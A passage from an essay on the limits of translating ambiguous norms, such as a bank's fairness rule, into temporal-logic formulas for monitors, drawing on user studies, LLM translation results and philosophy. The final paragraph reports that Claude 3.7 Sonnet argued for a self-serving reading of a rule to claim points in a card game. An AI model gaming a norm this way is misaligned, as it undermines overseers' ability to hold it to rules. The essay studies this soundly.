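The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants leaned towards approval, which made them accurate on valid specifications and poor at spotting the ones that allowed a defeat. Replacing the symbols with English words didn't significantly improve their accuracy, although they preferred that format. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score better, but they were just as confident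 when they were wrong.

The goal in this experiment was clear because everyone knew what winning meant. A norm's author may have a less definite goal, which could make the task harder, but will also know the subject better than someone who has just learned a game. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable by people, and found that none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

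The gap was still there when Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements five times each for *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. Each of the 450 formulas came with a short explanation of how its parts matched the requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend a tool that draws a formula as a timeline, so that a developer without training in logic can compare the timeline with the requirement.

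The researchers judged about three quarters of the formulas correct. They found the explanations helpful for difficult formulas, but they didn't test the explanations or the timelines on non-experts, the group they recommend them for. The people who wrote the requirements didn't take part either. So the study measured how often models produce a translation that two specialists consider faithful, and the benefit to everyone else is a reasonable guess.

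One of their examples suggests why explanations may not be enough. A requirement allows manual override of an automatic system except under two special conditions, and the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. A typical formula was

G ((automatic ∧ ¬condition1 ∧ ¬condition2) → X override_allowed).

This formula requires the system to allow an override when neither condition applies, but it doesn't forbid one when a condition does apply. An accurate explanation might be "When neither condition applies, the system allows an override." Most people would take that to mean that the system allows one only then, so they would approve the wrong formula.

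### If the clarification is ambiguous too

An engineer who doubts a formula can ask the author what the norm means. But the answer will also be in words, which may have several readings. If every clarification needs another, asking more questions will never settle what the norm means.

This can happen even to specialists. When Fantechi and colleagues explain the sentence about the boiler, they restate it as "each physical unit is connected to a control unit". The original has "the control unit", which suggests that there is only one, so their paraphrase is more ambiguous than the original.

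The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a similar regress in his *Philosophical Investigations*. If people could follow a rule only by interpreting it, they would need another rule for the interpretation, and so on. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that people show it in what they count as obeying or breaking the rule in actual cases.

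That suggests asking the author about behaviour instead of words, as a program does when it shows a distinguishing trace. The author can look at a record of what the bank did and answer "that's a violation" without defining anything. Lahiri reports some evidence that concrete cases help. The TiCoder system shows programmers an input and an output on which candidate programs disagree. For a task such as finding the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, they evaluated 84% of AI-written programs correctly with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, not the developers' own projects, but the improvement is large.

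Each answer settles the case it is about, but the author hasn't judged any of the others. ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, studied how much a set of examples can convey. They show that if the examples are finite traces, most fragments of LTL contain formulas that no finite number of examples can single out. One of their cases, which comes from earlier work, fits the bank's norm surprisingly well. Suppose the author means that Ana and Ben should both have a fair day at the same time:

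F (T(Ana) ∧ T(Ben)).

A rival formula requires fair treatment of Ana, then of Ben on the same day or later, then of Ana on the same day or later, and so on for 100 turns. If a record contains a day when both are treated fairly, that day satisfies all 100 turns. Otherwise, each turn needs a new day, so the record must be at least 100 days long. The two formulas therefore give the same result on every shorter record. An engineer can rule out this rival by showing the author longer records, but ruling out a similar formula with 1,000 turns would take a record of at least 1,000 days.

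Nobody would intend the rival formula, and a limit on formula size like the one Roy and Huang use would exclude formulas like it. They also offer a statistical guarantee, based on testing the final formula on fresh traces. If a formula is wrong on more than 1% of traces, the chance that it passes 299 random tests is less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. So an author who judges 299 random traces and agrees with the formula each time has good evidence that it is nearly always right. But the traces must resemble those the real system will produce, and they will probably not include a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

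ten Cate and colleagues suggest another way to cover more cases, which is to show the author a pattern in place of a single trace. "Any number of days without a test, then a day with one" covers infinitely many records at once. An author who accepts them all has ruled out every deadline, however long. Unfortunately, the pattern contains the phrase "any number", which is a quantifier, so the author again has to interpret a general statement. Concrete judgements do stop the regress, but only for the cases that somebody has shown the author.

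### If the norm has many authors

A board or legislature often adopts a norm after a debate in which its members disagreed, so there may be no single intention for the formula to match. Members who want different deadlines can all vote for a sentence without one, and they may be able to agree only because it leaves the question open. Asking the drafter would reveal only the drafter's view, and an engineer who encodes one reading gives some members a result they couldn't win in the debate.

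The board can still meet again and decide the question. Börger describes formalisation similarly, as a task in which the customer and the software designer "have to come to a common understanding" of what to build. On this view, the engineer's formula only has to match the new decision.

However, the result can depend on how the board decides. Suppose three board members disagree about whom "everyone" covers in the bank's norm. The board votes on two records, one in which the bank mistreats Cara, the newcomer, and one in which it sells the data of Ana, the former customer.

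| Board member's reading | Is mistreating Cara a violation? | Is selling Ana's data a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers at the start | No | Yes |
| Current customers | Yes | No |
| Anyone who has ever been a customer | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

The majority's verdicts fit only the third reading, which two of the three members reject. If the board had voted on the readings, each would have received one vote. The bank may be content with its usual procedure, but the outcome is then a new decision, not evidence of what the board meant before. This matters to Ana if the bank sold her data last year, when the norm's meaning was still unsettled.

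Some groups will also refuse to decide. A legislature may deliberately leave a term open so that a regulator or court can settle it case by case. Encoding any one reading would go against that intention. An engineer could instead have the monitor report a violation only when the bank breaks the norm on every reading, for example by mistreating Ben, who has been a customer throughout. A person would then decide cases where the readings differ, such as Cara's and Ana's.

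### If nobody imagined the case

A single author with a clear intention may still have no view about some cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Its authors presumably had cars and buses in mind, and may never have considered whether a child's electric toy car counts.

Suppose that two years after the bank adopts its norm, customers start sending AI agents to negotiate their loans. The bank's system gives worse terms to customers whose agents negotiate badly, mostly those with the cheapest agents. The norm's author had no opinion about this when writing "Everyone will be treated fairly", so nobody could have discovered one by asking what the norm meant. The bank's records will still either satisfy or violate the formula, depending on how an engineer happened to define T(x).

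Showing the author records in advance doesn't solve this problem, because the person or program that makes up the records may not include the case. If a program does generate it, the author may not know what to answer. TiCoder accepts "Undef" as well as "Yes" and "No", but Roy and Huang's method needs a yes or no to every question about a trace, so a guess could become part of the norm.

The bank can revise the norm once the case arises, as legislatures do with laws. The author can then see what happened, and will probably judge it better than they would have judged a hypothetical. Revision works well when mistakes are found quickly and the bank can correct them, for example by repaying customers who were charged too much.

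Revision works less well when nobody notices the problem. A monitor whose formula doesn't cover the new kind of unfairness will report that the bank is complying, so the bank has to learn of the unfairness from complaints or from someone who examines its decisions without relying on the formula. Revision also comes too late for irreversible harms, such as the release of private medical records. And the revised formula is still a translation of what the author now wants, so it can contain the same kinds of mistake as the first.

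### LaCroix's argument and translation in advance

The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues more broadly that linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment. LaCroix first discussed language and alignment in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), and later in the *Philosophical Studies* version, *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*. An AI system's "values" here are its objective functions, the quantities that its designers have it maximise. The later paper connects alignment with principal–agent problems, in which one party acts on behalf of another who may have different aims or less information, as an employee does for an employer.

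In those terms, the norm's author is the principal and the AI system is the agent. Translating a norm once, before deployment, amounts to sending the agent a single message and allowing no further communication. If LaCroix is right, a system that can process only formulas lacks something that robust alignment requires, however carefully the engineer wrote them.

This follows less directly for the bank. The author and the engineer communicate in ordinary language while they work out the formula, and someone could say that this satisfies LaCroix's condition. To show that a translation made in advance is inadequate, the argument needs the further premise that communication has to continue while the system is running. The unforeseen cases support this premise, because when customers start sending AI agents, the author needs some way to learn about it and to tell the bank's system what to do.

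The claim is also about values, and a formal constraint need not express any. A monitor can block refunds above $42 even if the agent it monitors doesn't understand why the limit exists. For a narrow prohibition like this, a translation made in advance may be good enough for years. LaCroix's argument applies more strongly to encoding a norm like "Everyone will be treated fairly" once and expecting the formula to guide every later decision.

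Even if an agent must be able to discuss its norms, that ability may not be sufficient. The agent can also use it to argue for the reading that suits it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it claimed 90 points in the card game. A fixed formula at least prevents the agent from reinterpreting the norm during a task. The bank could keep that advantage by letting the agent report cases that the norm doesn't seem to fit, but allowing only the norm's author to approve changes to the formula.
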